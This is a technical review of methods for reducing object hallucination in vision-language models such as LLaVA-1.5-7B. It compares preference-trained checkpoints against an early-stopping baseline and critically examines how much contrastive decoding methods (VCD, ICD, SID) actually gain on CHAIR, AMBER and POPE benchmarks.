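With H for the hallucination rate, the results come down to three quantities:

raw gain = H(base) − H(trained)

stopping-controlled gain = H(base, stopped at equal recall) − H(trained)

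stopping share = 1 − (stopping-controlled gain / raw gain)

RLAIF-V lowers CHAIR_I from 14.39 to 3.39, a raw gain of 11.00 points. When the base model stops early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall of 68%, its CHAIR_I is about 7.65. Early stopping therefore reproduces about 6.7 points of the raw gain, a stopping share of 61%. The other 4.3 points are the stopping-controlled gain, which is RLAIF-V's lead over the base model at equal recall.

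Lee repeated the analysis on 500 other COCO images and on AMBER, where Cover takes the place of recall. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Images | Model | Raw gain | Stopping-controlled gain | Stopping share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, first set | RLAIF-V | 11.00 | 4.26 [2.62, 6.08] | 61% |
| | CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 [0.97, 4.13] | 77% |
| | CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 [−0.03, 2.75] | 86% |
| | HA-DPO | 2.32 | −1.49 [−4.40, 1.30] | 164% |
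| COCO, held-out set | RLAIF-V | 11.86 | 4.99 [3.53, 6.43] | 58% |
| | CHAIR-DPO | 11.84 | 4.61 [3.10, 6.11] | 61% |
| | CSR | 9.62 | 2.46 [1.10, 3.58] | 74% |
| | HA-DPO | 4.18 | 1.09 [−0.39, 3.06] | 74% |
| AMBER | RLAIF-V | 4.46 | 3.58 [2.57, 4.57] | 20% |
| | CHAIR-DPO | 4.39 | 1.56 [0.92, 2.30] | 64% |
| | CSR | 3.09 | −0.10 [−0.70, 0.55] | 103% |
| | HA-DPO | 0.89 | −0.14 [−1.04, 0.68] | 115% |

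RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO keep a clear gain on all three sets of images. CSR keeps a small gain on COCO and none on AMBER. HA-DPO's raw gain is so small that its stopping share, which is calculated by dividing by that gain, is nearly meaningless. On the first COCO set, the interval for this share runs from −432% to 897%.

The AMBER result for RLAIF-V is the best evidence in the study that preference training can do more than make a model cautious. RLAIF-V lowers the CHAIR score from 7.5 to 3.0 but lowers Cover only from 51.8 to 50.0, so the base model hardly has to stop early to match that Cover score.

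CHAIR_I counts repeated mentions, however, and this flatters the trained models. Even at equal recall they write longer captions than the shortened base model, with more mentions of objects. Multiplying the number of mentions per caption by CHAIR_I gives the number of hallucinated mentions. In each cell, the trained model comes first and the base model, stopped at equal recall, comes second (first COCO set):

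| Model | Words | Object mentions | Hallucinated mentions | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 / 52 | 5.5 / 4.6 | 0.19 / 0.35 | 14.8 / 22.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 / 48 | 5.9 / 4.2 | 0.23 / 0.26 | 14.0 / 18.6 |
| CSR | 75 / 49 | 6.2 / 4.3 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 21.0 / 20.0 |
| HA-DPO | 84 / 67 | 7.2 / 5.8 | 0.87 / 0.61 | 38.6 / 34.6 |

RLAIF-V's captions contain about half as many hallucinated mentions as the shortened base captions. CSR's captions contain slightly more than the base captions, and its remaining lead of 1.28 points in CHAIR_I comes from repeating real objects more often. CHAIR-DPO's captions contain modestly fewer hallucinated mentions than the base captions, and its advantage in CHAIR_S is clearer.

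### Why caption length is a poor guide

Comparing models at equal length, as LeHaCE does, would suggest that these models aren't especially cautious. RLAIF-V writes slightly more words than the base model but names a third fewer distinct objects. Matching its length therefore requires no early stopping, so the stopping share is 0%. For the other three models on the first COCO set, matching length with the same EOS bias gives stopping shares of 14 to 24%. Lee didn't run LeHaCE's own regression over many prompts.

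If the trained models lost recall because they stopped too soon, they should regain it when they write more. Lee tested this by subtracting up to 10 from their EOS scores. The table shows the best recall each model reached on COCO while fewer than 5% of its captions hit the token limit.

| Model | Words before and after | Lost recall recovered | Added mentions that name a new category |
|---|---|---|---|
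| RLAIF-V | 93 → 98 | 2% | 6 of 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 → 117 | 9% | 38 of 989 |
| CSR | 75 → 90 | 4% | 19 of 529 |

Nearly all of the added mentions repeat categories that the caption already named. In one example, RLAIF-V adds a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake, although the caption already covers the people and the cake. HA-DPO recovered 58% of the recall it had lost, but that loss was small. On AMBER, the recovered share of Cover was somewhat higher, but at most 24% for the three models in the table.

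The base model's caption of the same image names just under half of the object categories that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR miss. To restore missed objects, Lee appended a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." to the trained model's caption when only the base caption named the object and the base model had given its name a high enough probability. Lee set the probability threshold on the first COCO set and tested the method on the held-out one.

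| Model | Recall before and after | Hallucinated among distinct objects, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80.1 | 26.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 66.4 → 79.2 | 8.4 → 21.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6 → 79.5 | 7.6 → 25.0 |
| CSR | 64.7 → 79.7 | 12.2 → 25.8 |

Recall returns almost to the base model's level, but most of the gain in accuracy disappears because more than half of the appended objects aren't in the image. Compared with a base model stopped at the same recall, only RLAIF-V still has a clear advantage (3.1 points), while CHAIR-DPO and CSR retain little of theirs. The procedure is a crude way to restore objects, so a better one might preserve more of the gain.

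### Does the training work by stopping?

The stopping share measures how well an untrained alternative does on the same scores, so a share of 61% doesn't mean that 61% of the training's effect consists of stopping earlier. Lee makes no causal claim about training. The simplest such claim, that training makes the model stop earlier, is contradicted by RLAIF-V's captions, which are longer than the base model's.

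Shortening captions and preference training can reach similar scores in different ways. LLaVA-1.5-7B is less accurate later in a caption, so cutting its captions short removes many doubtful objects. A preference-trained model can also leave out doubtful objects, but use the space to describe the obvious ones in more detail. That would fit the long captions, the low recall and the repetition in any added text.

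Lee also measured how training changed the probabilities of individual words. The test keeps the base model's captions fixed and computes how probable each object mention is under the trained model. The captions contain 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of hallucinated ones. RLAIF-V made the hallucinated objects about 1,000 times less probable (geometric mean) than under the base model, but it also made the real objects about 15 times less probable. Some of the drop in both may reflect a different writing style, because RLAIF-V is scored on sentences it wouldn't have written.

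The ratio between the two drops measures how selectively training lowered the probability of hallucinated objects. If training improved recognition, the ratio should shrink when the model gets the wrong image.

| Model | Ratio with the right image | Ratio with a wrong image |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 67 | 2.3 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| CSR | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| HA-DPO | 1.1 | 1.2 |

RLAIF-V passes this test easily. For the others, the ratio is no larger with the right image than with the wrong one, so any selectivity they gained comes from the text. For instance, CHAIR-DPO might have learned which words are often hallucinated, whatever the image. That would improve its score at equal recall without making it better at recognizing objects.

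### Training a model when to stop

One method that predates Lee's study does work by getting the model to stop writing sooner. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argue that detailed training captions teach models to keep writing beyond what they can make out in the image. Whenever a training caption continues, the ordinary loss raises the probability of the next word and lowers that of every other token, including the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. This discourages the model from stopping even where it otherwise would have.

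Their remedy leaves EOS out of the calculation at every position where the training caption continues. The probability of the correct word y then becomes

p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ_{v ≠ EOS} exp(z_v)

where z is a token's score. At the end of the caption they use the ordinary loss, so the model still learns to stop there but no longer learns not to stop elsewhere.

Yue and colleagues first tested whether the decision to stop depends on the image. They fed LLaVA-1.5-7B existing captions and measured the probability of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token after each sentence. Adding noise to the image raised this probability, while pasting a second image beside the first or hiding part of the caption lowered it. The model therefore seems to compare the caption so far with the image, and becomes more likely to stop when little remains to be described.

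They then trained the model further on its original instruction data with the new loss. Decoding was greedy, and each result comes from a single run on 500 COCO images:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Length (words) | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.6 | 50.0 | 15.4 | 77.1 |
| After training with the new loss | 76.2 | 36.8 | 11.3 | 74.3 |

Further training with the ordinary loss left hallucination at about its original level, so the reduction came from the change to the loss. The shorter captions left out 367 objects that the original model's captions mentioned, and 263 of these (72%) were hallucinated. In the original captions as a whole, only about 27% of the objects were hallucinated.

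Truncating the captions or raising the EOS score with a length penalty worked less well, because each either left more hallucinations or lost more recall. The EOS bias in Lee's results is a similarly blunt way to stop early, so the base model might do better with a rule that stops at better moments. If so, Lee's stopping shares understate how much of the gain shorter captions could reproduce.

The result of changing the prompt supports the same conclusion. When Lee asked the base model to describe the images briefly, it had a CHAIR_I of 11.5 at a recall of 79.0, compared with 13.2 for early stopping at the same recall. That difference could be due to chance, but a similar one on AMBER was statistically significant.

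Yue and colleagues' method did not improve POPE accuracy, which was 86.9% before and 86.8% after. One would expect this from a change that affects only when a caption ends.

### Fewer wrong objects or more right answers?

Whether a trained model is better overall depends on how bad it is to miss an object compared with inventing one. Object F1 weights the two errors equally. It is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision, the share of distinct named objects that are real, and R is recall. The base model has an F1 of 76.9, with 73.6% precision and 80.5% recall. RLAIF-V has an F1 of 78.7, with 92.6% precision and 68.4% recall.

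None of the four trained models improves F1 by a statistically significant amount on either COCO set:

| Model | Change in F1, first set | Change in F1, held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | +1.8 [−0.01, 4.0] | +0.5 [−1.3, 2.2] |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.4 [−2.4, 1.8] | −0.5 [−2.4, 1.3] |
| CSR | −1.2 [−3.1, 0.9] | −2.0 [−3.9, −0.2] |
| HA-DPO | +0.4 [−1.0, 1.9] | +1.2 [−0.2, 2.4] |

The training can still be useful to someone who acts on a caption without seeing the image, since they may well accept a few omissions to avoid invented objects. But that reader could also make the base model stop sooner, and the result would be about as good as with CSR training.

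On POPE's yes/no questions, caution appears as a lower yes ratio. In the random set, where yes is the correct answer to 50% of the questions, RLAIF-V answers yes to 33.5% and the base model to 40.6%. Accuracy falls from 88.4% for the base model to 82.8% for RLAIF-V. To see whether anything else had changed, Lee added a constant to the base model's preference for yes over no until its yes ratio matched that of each trained model. The adjusted base model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of the trained model's for all four checkpoints and all three sets of questions, and the two gave the same answer to at least 94% of the questions.

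Even RLAIF-V, whose captions show somewhat better use of the image, is no better than the base model at telling present objects from absent ones when asked directly. CSR's yes ratio and accuracy hardly changed. Training on long responses may not carry over to one-word answers.

### Training that keeps coverage up

Lower coverage isn't an inevitable result of preference training. *TARS* (2025) reports these AMBER scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding:

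| Version | CHAIR | Cover | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.6 | 51.7 | 35.4 |
| DPO | 4.9 | 56.6 | 26.4 |
| TARS | 2.4 | 59.6 | 13.2 |

TARS adds a step to DPO that alters the prompt words least related to the image, so that the model can't rely on them. It also adds a term that keeps the model's internal states stable despite these changes. But plain DPO already raised Cover by 4.9 points here.

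Early stopping can't reproduce this result, because cutting a caption can only remove objects. The models must have learned to name more real objects, and the lower CHAIR score means they didn't just name more of everything. *TARS* also gives identical AMBER scores for a version of the 13B model, so one set may be a copying error. Such an error wouldn't affect the result for plain DPO.

Compagnoni and colleagues list other trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with a higher Cover than the base model's 51.7, including mDPO at 52.4 and MFPO at 55.7. mDPO and MFPO have CHAIR scores of 4.4 and 4.1, compared with 3.0 for the most aggressive version of CHAIR-DPO. Ranking by hallucination alone therefore puts CHAIR-DPO first, even though its Cover is 9 points lower than MFPO's.

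Lee's study can't establish what preference training does in general, because it tests four checkpoints chosen for their lower recall. It is also limited to one base model, one prompt and object hallucinations, and it uses greedy decoding for all of its captions.

### Sampling and newer models

Tests of the same trained checkpoint under both greedy decoding and sampling appear to be rare. Nam and Jeong ran one with ViPSy, their preference-trained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. To build its training pairs, they have the model caption an image, then have an image generator draw new pictures from the captions. A judge model lists the objects that the original and the new pictures share. The captioning model then writes several captions with this list as a hint, and the judge picks the best and the worst.

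The base model and ViPSy were tested with greedy decoding (temperature 0) and five times with sampling at temperature 0.7. The sampling figures are averages over the five runs, with standard deviations.

| Metric | Base, greedy | ViPSy, greedy | Base, sampling | ViPSy, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER CHAIR | 7.9 | 1.8 | 9.3 ± 0.8 | 2.0 ± 0.3 |
| AMBER Hal | 36.8 | 9.6 | 41.7 ± 3.0 | 10.2 ± 1.3 |
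| Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination | 51.3 | 4.0 | 53.0 ± 1.9 | 4.1 ± 0.4 |

ViPSy's gain remains when both models switch from greedy decoding to sampling, and it grows slightly. Sampling adds 1.4 points to the base model's AMBER CHAIR score but only 0.2 to ViPSy's, perhaps because training leaves less probability on wrong objects. Comparing a sampled base model with a greedily decoded ViPSy would overstate the gain as 7.5 points instead of 6.1, though most of it would still be real.

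Gains on newer models are much smaller. At temperature 0, ViPSy lowered the AMBER CHAIR score from 5.0 to 4.1 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 4.3 to 3.9 on InternVL3.5-8B and from 5.9 to 4.1 on Kimi-VL. These are reductions of 9 to 31%, compared with 77% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The three models hallucinated less before training, so there was less to correct. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, the gain is smaller than the 1.4 points that sampling added to LLaVA-1.5-7B's score, so a mismatch in decoding settings could matter more for newer models.

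Nam and Jeong don't report Cover with these results, so for every model, it is unknown how much of ViPSy's gain the base model could match by stopping early.

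## Does contrastive decoding beat plain greedy decoding?

The best-known contrastive decoding methods mostly don't beat greedy decoding. They improve on sampling, but so does greedy decoding, which needs about half the computation. When visual contrastive decoding (VCD) also selects tokens greedily, it scores about a point higher than plain greedy decoding on the easiest POPE questions, but it loses more than that on harder ones. Tests of its captions give conflicting results. The strongest evidence for contrastive decoding comes from a later method, self-introspective decoding (SID). Its developers report fewer hallucinations than with greedy decoding on four models, but an independent test found more.

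### Two passes and a subtraction

Contrastive decoding starts from an idea about where hallucinations come from. A language model has learned from text that bananas are yellow, and it falls back on such associations when the image gives it little to go on. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* illustrates this with a picture of a black banana. As noise covers the picture, "black" loses probability, and the model comes to favor "yellow" and "green". VCD provokes this failure on purpose and subtracts it, picking each token in four steps:

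1. Run the model on the real image, the prompt and the text so far. This gives a score z(y) for every candidate token y.
2. Run it again with the same text and a copy of the image covered in Gaussian noise. This gives a second score, z′(y).
3. Combine the two: z_cd(y) = (1 + α) z(y) − α z′(y).
4. Remove implausible tokens, then pick one of the rest by sampling or greedy decoding.

The formula in step 3 equals z(y) + α[z(y) − z′(y)], so a token's score rises if it is higher with the real image than with the noised one. The usual value of α is 1. Suppose "yellow" scores 2.0 with the real image and 2.2 with the noised one, while "black" scores 1.5 and 0.5. The combined scores are 1.8 for "yellow" and 2.5 for "black", so greedy decoding now picks "black", the correct color.

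For a yes/no question, only the difference between the two answers matters. If m is the score of yes minus the score of no, and m′ is the same difference with the noised image, then

m_cd = m + α(m − m′)

If noise makes the model less likely to answer yes, the subtraction makes it more likely to do so, whether or not the object is in the image.

Other contrastive methods alter the input to the second pass in different ways. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and puts a misleading role in front of the prompt. One prefix in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) tells the model to act as a confused object detector and give only a vague impression of the picture. Papers give different formulas for ICD. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, write it as z − λz′, and the ICD paper sets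 λ to 1. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* instead uses the VCD formula for all three methods. If both passes gave identical scores, the VCD formula would leave them unchanged, but z − z′ would make every remaining token equally probable.

In SID's second pass, Huo and colleagues run the first few layers of the language model normally, rank the image tokens by how much attention they receive, and keep only the lowest 10% for the remaining layers. The image and the prompt stay the same. For a question about a cup in the foreground, the remaining tokens mostly show the background. The second pass should then produce objects that fit the scene but aren't there, which are the mistakes worth subtracting. It also takes less compute because it processes far fewer tokens. On one set of POPE questions, SID took 668 seconds, compared with 904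 for VCD and 494 for ordinary decoding.

Newer variants keep the VCD formula but change the second input. *Mask What Matters* (2026) removes the most prominent visual evidence instead of adding noise to the whole image. LayerCD takes its second set of image features from an early layer of the image encoder. *CONCOR* (2026) is a benchmark for contrastive decoding.

### When the constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding

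The subtraction can promote nonsense. In the banana example, a token that scored −4 with the real image and −11 with the noised one would end up at 3, ahead of "black". Step 4 prevents this with a plausibility constraint, which keeps a token only if

p(y) ≥ β × (probability of the most probable token)

Both probabilities come from the real image, before any subtraction. The usual threshold is β = 0.1.

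Suppose there are only two possible answers and the less likely one has probability p. The constraint removes it when

p < β(1 − p), which means p < β / (1 + β)

For β = 0.1 the limit is 1/11, or 9.1%. If the less likely answer's probability is below that, only the other answer remains, so sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "Is there a cell phone in the image?" with 8.8% on yes and 91.2% on no. A tenth of 91.2% is 9.12%, so the constraint removes yes, and sampling returns the correct no every time. Without the constraint, it would return yes about once in eleven tries. If the split were 10% to 90%, both answers would remain. The limit rises to one third for β = 0.5, and for β = 1 only the top answer remains.

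Under greedy decoding without a subtraction, the constraint has no effect, because the top token always passes. With a subtraction, the constraint lets VCD reverse a yes/no answer only if the losing answer had at least 1/11 of the probability.

### How VCD's gain depends on the baseline

The main results in the VCD paper compare VCD with direct sampling, but its supplement tests other decoding rules as well. These are LLaVA-1.5's accuracies on POPE's random questions with COCO images:

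| Decoding rule | Without VCD | With VCD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 50, temperature 1.5 | 79.28 | 86.97 | 7.69 |
| Top-k 50 | 83.04 | 87.49 | 4.45 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 84.91 | 87.82 | 2.91 |
| Top-k 50, temperature 0.7 | 85.17 | 87.94 | 2.77 |
| Greedy | 87.10 | 88.49 | 1.39 |

Accuracy varies by only 1.5 points with VCD but by almost 8 without it, so most of the difference between a large gain and a small one comes from the baseline. A paper could report an improvement of nearly 8 points or of little more than 1 for the same method.

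The 1.4 points that remain under greedy decoding come from more correct yes answers about present objects, while hallucinations more than tripled with VCD. VCD raised recall from 76.3% to 84.6% but lowered precision from 97.3% to 91.8%. The set has 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones, so correct yes answers rose from about 1,144 to 1,268 and false ones from about 31 to 114.

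### More yes answers

Yin and colleagues argue that VCD's only effect on POPE is to make the model say yes more often, which helps when the model says yes too rarely and hurts when it doesn't. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding throughout, and added two methods unrelated to hallucination. One appends a request to answer yes if possible. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. The table shows accuracy, with the yes ratio in brackets. GQA is a second collection of images.

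| Questions | Greedy | VCD | SID | Prompt favoring yes | Rule favoring yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 87.1 (39.2) | 88.6 (46.4) | 87.9 (42.4) | 87.6 (40.2) | 89.6 (44.2) |
| COCO, popular | 85.8 (40.4) | 86.2 (48.8) | 85.1 (45.1) | 86.2 (41.6) | 87.3 (46.5) |
| COCO, adversarial | 83.6 (42.6) | 81.9 (53.1) | 82.3 (47.9) | 83.7 (44.0) | 83.6 (50.1) |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9 (53.9) | 78.0 (63.3) | 79.9 (57.8) | 80.5 (55.9) | 76.4 (65.9) |

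On random COCO questions, the base model answers yes only 39% of the time, although yes is correct for half of them, so shifting its answers towards yes corrects more than it makes wrong. On adversarial GQA questions, the base model already answers yes too often, and every method in the table lowers accuracy. Averaged over the three COCO sets, VCD scores 85.6 and plain greedy decoding 85.5, while the rule that favors yes scores 86.8. The rule shows that a method can improve accuracy on POPE's random questions without making better use of the image. It isn't a remedy for hallucination, since it lowers accuracy on GQA.

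VCD shifts answers toward yes because of its second pass, which runs the model on a noised image. On yes/no questions, the noise mostly makes the model miss objects, although VCD's developers expected it to make the model invent them. When Yin and colleagues took answers from the noised images alone, the yes ratio on random COCO questions fell from 39.2% to 28.2%. VCD subtracts this tendency to say no, which makes yes more likely. Yin and colleagues also give an example from outside POPE, in which the model was asked how many uncut fruits a picture showed. It wrongly answered four on the original image and three, two and zero as noise was added, and VCD still answered four.

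They report the same pattern for SID's second pass, but its accuracy of 79.0% and yes ratio of 23.6% can't both be right. Half of the correct answers are yes, so a model that answers yes to only 23.6% of the questions could reach at most 73.6% accuracy, by getting every yes right.

### The constraint without the subtraction

Under sampling, the plausibility constraint is a second source of gains. Yin and colleagues applied it alone, with no second pass, and compared it with the full methods on GQA. The model is again LLaVA-1.5-7B, and all columns except the last use sampling.

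| GQA questions | Sampling | Constraint alone | VCD | ICD | SID | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 89.4 |
| Popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 84.0 |
| Adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 80.9 |

The constraint alone accounts for over 90% of VCD's gain on the popular and adversarial questions, and for more than half on the random ones. It matches or beats ICD and SID in every row.

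The constraint closes only a fifth to two sevenths of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding here, although Yin and colleagues describe it as turning one into the other. Much of the gap remains because the constraint keeps the less likely answer when it has between 9% and 50% of the probability, so sampling still picks it some of the time. Greedy decoding beats every contrastive method in the table by at least 2.8 points.

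The split is different on random COCO questions, where the constraint raises accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4% and VCD reaches 87.8%, slightly above greedy decoding's 87.1%. The push towards yes probably explains the rest of VCD's gain, since this is the set where that push helps. ICD's accuracy, F1 and yes ratio match those of the constraint alone to the last decimal on all six sets from COCO and A-OKVQA, a third image collection. Either ICD's subtraction changed no answers in these runs or someone copied a set of figures by mistake.

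Huo and colleagues ran the complementary test, removing the constraint and keeping the subtraction. On random COCO questions, VCD's accuracy with sampling fell from 87.7% to 83.3%, and ICD's fell from 86.9% to 82.7%. Both were below the 84.9% of ordinary sampling, so the subtraction alone made sampling less accurate for these two methods.

The VCD paper contains a similar hint. It reports scores on MME's perception questions for several thresholds, again with LLaVA-1.5 and sampling. VCD scored 1,299 without the constraint, 1,341 with β = 0.1 and 1,474 with β = 0.5, compared with 1,279 for ordinary sampling. The paper treats this as evidence that the constraint helps VCD. But Yin and colleagues got 1,475 from plain greedy decoding, and their sampling baseline was nearly the same at 1,282, so VCD's best setting only matches plain greedy decoding. When they combined VCD with greedy decoding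 at the usual threshold, the score fell to 1,390.

### Does the subtraction single out hallucinations?

A control that matches VCD's score doesn't prove that VCD works the same way. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding* examines VCD's subtraction step directly, using LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. The base model hallucinated an object in about 260 of its yes answers and was correct in 3,453. A method that targets hallucination should push the hallucinated answers away from yes and leave the correct ones unchanged.

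The study measures each push in log-odds, the score of yes minus the score of no. It also computes an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a stronger push away from yes than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUC is 0.5 if the push is unrelated to whether the answer is hallucinated.

| Method | AUC | Mean push, hallucinated answers | Mean push, correct answers | Hallucinated answers pushed towards yes |
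|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD strengthens nearly every hallucinated answer, and its AUC is indistinguishable from chance. ICD shifts answers in the right direction, but far too little to matter, because the median yes answer had a lead of 3.16, or a probability of about 96%. SID separates correct answers from hallucinated ones somewhat, but only by strengthening the correct ones more.

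A likely reason is that the spoiled pass still contains much of the information about whether the object is there. This is clearest for ICD, whose second pass uses the undamaged image. The subtraction largely cancels information present in both passes.

An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test was too crude. To check, the study tested an artificial push aimed at hallucinations, which had an AUC of about 0.89. It also found that the test would have detected a targeted push of 0.15 added to VCD's own push, which averaged 24 times that size.

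The AUC test covers only questions that the model answered with yes, and VCD's useful changes are mostly from no to yes. A second test includes every question. It replaces the subtraction with one constant, added to the log-odds of yes regardless of the image:

| Method | Accuracy with the method | Accuracy with its average push as a constant |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04 | 86.48 |
| ICD | 85.04 | 84.93 |
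| SID | 85.89 | 86.43 |

Greedy decoding scored 85.5, and the best constant, +0.84, scored about 86.9, close to the 86.8 that Yin and colleagues' rule averaged on the same three sets. For VCD and SID, adjusting each question separately was worse than adjusting all questions by the same amount. This is strong evidence that, at least for this model, the two methods' gains on POPE come from a changed threshold for answering yes.

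For captions, the study replaced the subtraction with random noise of about the same size and kept the constraint. Sampled captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIR_S of 57.2 with VCD and 51.4 with noise. For SID, the figures were 51.8 and 51.5. The noise should not have helped, yet it also did better than the constraint alone, which scored 53.4. Chance or an unreported difference between the runs may have contributed, so the test supports the claim that noise does no worse than VCD, but not that noise is useful.

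The study also recorded how the subtraction changed the scores of object words among the ten best candidates at each step. It concludes that contrastive decoding carries no signal about hallucination in captions either, because most real and hallucinated words move in the same direction. For SID that conclusion is too strong. Raising all candidates equally has no effect on which one wins, so the relative change is what counts:

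| Model | VCD, real words | VCD, hallucinated words | SID, real words | SID, hallucinated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.51 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.33 | −0.25 | +0.57 | +0.23 |
| InternVL3-8B | −0.03 | −0.02 | +1.08 | +0.43 |

VCD treats the two groups almost alike. SID favors real words on all three models, by 0.3 to 0.7 on average, which suggests that it has an effect VCD lacks. But these averages pool many steps, so they don't show how often SID changes a wrong word into a right one.

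### Conflicting results on captions

Three studies have measured CHAIR_S for VCD and SID, and they disagree on whether either method helps. Yin and colleagues don't name the model for their scores, but it is probably LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model in the other rows.

| Study | Decoding | No subtraction | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | Greedy | 49.6 | 46.8 | 44.2 |
| Huo and colleagues | Sampling | 51.3 | 48.0 | 45.0 |
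| Yin and colleagues | Greedy | 21.6 | 25.4 | 24.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | Sampling | 23.2 | 25.8 | 25.2 |
| *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding* | Sampling | 57.4 | 57.2 | 51.8 |

Compared with greedy decoding, VCD and SID improve results in the tests by Huo and colleagues but worsen them in those by Yin and colleagues. Yin and colleagues also find that both methods worsen results under sampling. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding* finds no change for VCD and a clear gain for SID.

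Caption length may be part of the reason these results differ. Huo and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and the sampling-only study allowed 1,024. Yin and colleagues state no limit, but their greedy score of 21.6 suggests one of about 64. But a short limit alone doesn't explain why VCD did harm. In the REVIS tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VCD did slightly better than the unmodified model at 64 tokens and slightly worse at 512, the reverse of the pattern across these studies.

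*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding* concludes that no contrastive method matches greedy decoding on any of its three models. Its CHAIR scores, where lower is better, support this. With the usual threshold, greedy decoding scored 22.8 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 28.8 for VCD and 29.6 for SID. On InternVL3-8B, greedy decoding scored 29.4, compared with 33.5 for VCD and 33.2 for SID. But the contrastive methods also used sampling at temperature 1, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the contrastive subtraction from the effect of sampling. It shows that the methods as usually run are worse than greedy decoding, but not how the subtraction would affect greedy captions. The CHAIR comparison also omits ICD.

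Within the same data, it is fairer to compare VCD with sampling that uses only the constraint, since the two differ only in the subtraction. VCD's CHAIR_S is higher by 3.8 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 5.3 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3.8 on InternVL3-8B. In Yin and colleagues' sampled runs, it is higher by 3.4. The two critical studies report very different caption scores, but they agree closely that VCD's subtraction adds hallucinations once the constraint is in place. SID's subtraction lowers CHAIR_S by 1.6 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B but raises it by 6.1 and 3.5 on the two newer models.

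### The case for SID

Huo and colleagues made part of the argument against VCD and ICD before Yin and colleagues did. They found that both methods did slightly worse than greedy decoding on POPE's random questions and, under sampling, depended on the constraint. They concluded that noise and misleading prompts distort the second pass too crudely, and designed SID to distort it in a better way.

Some evidence supports this design. When LLaVA-1.5-7B captions images from only the 100 image tokens that receive the least attention, 38.7% of the objects it mentions are hallucinated. With VCD's noise the share is 16.9%, slightly above the 14.4% for clean images. SID's second pass therefore contains many more of the errors the method is meant to subtract. SID also kept most of its gain without the constraint. Under sampling, its CHAIR_S was 45.0 with the constraint and 46.5 without it, compared with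 51.3 for ordinary sampling. VCD's CHAIR_S rose to 51.9 without the constraint.

With greedy decoding, a 512-token limit and 500 images, SID had the lowest scores of the three methods on every model:

| Model | CHAIR_S, greedy | VCD | ICD | SID | CHAIR_I, greedy | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6 | 46.8 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 14.4 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 54.6 | 44.0 | 46.3 | 42.3 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.4 |
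| Shikra | 47.1 | 47.8 | 47.3 | 44.8 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42.9 | 41.1 | 42.1 | 38.1 | 13.2 | 12.9 | 12.6 | 11.3 |

Most of the gains for VCD and ICD are small enough to be due to chance. SID's gains are larger and appear in both metrics on all four models, so they are probably not due to chance. Huo and colleagues report neither recall nor caption length with these scores, so SID's gains could still come from shorter or less complete captions.

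The sampled results of Huo and colleagues and of Yin and colleagues are easier to reconcile than they look. With sampling, SID lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S by similar amounts, 6.3 points in the first paper and 5.6 in the second. But without SID, sampling scores 1.7 points higher than greedy decoding in the first paper and 7.4 points higher in the second. Sampled SID therefore beats plain greedy decoding by 4.6 points in the first and loses to it by 1.8 in the second. The two papers' greedy results still directly conflict.

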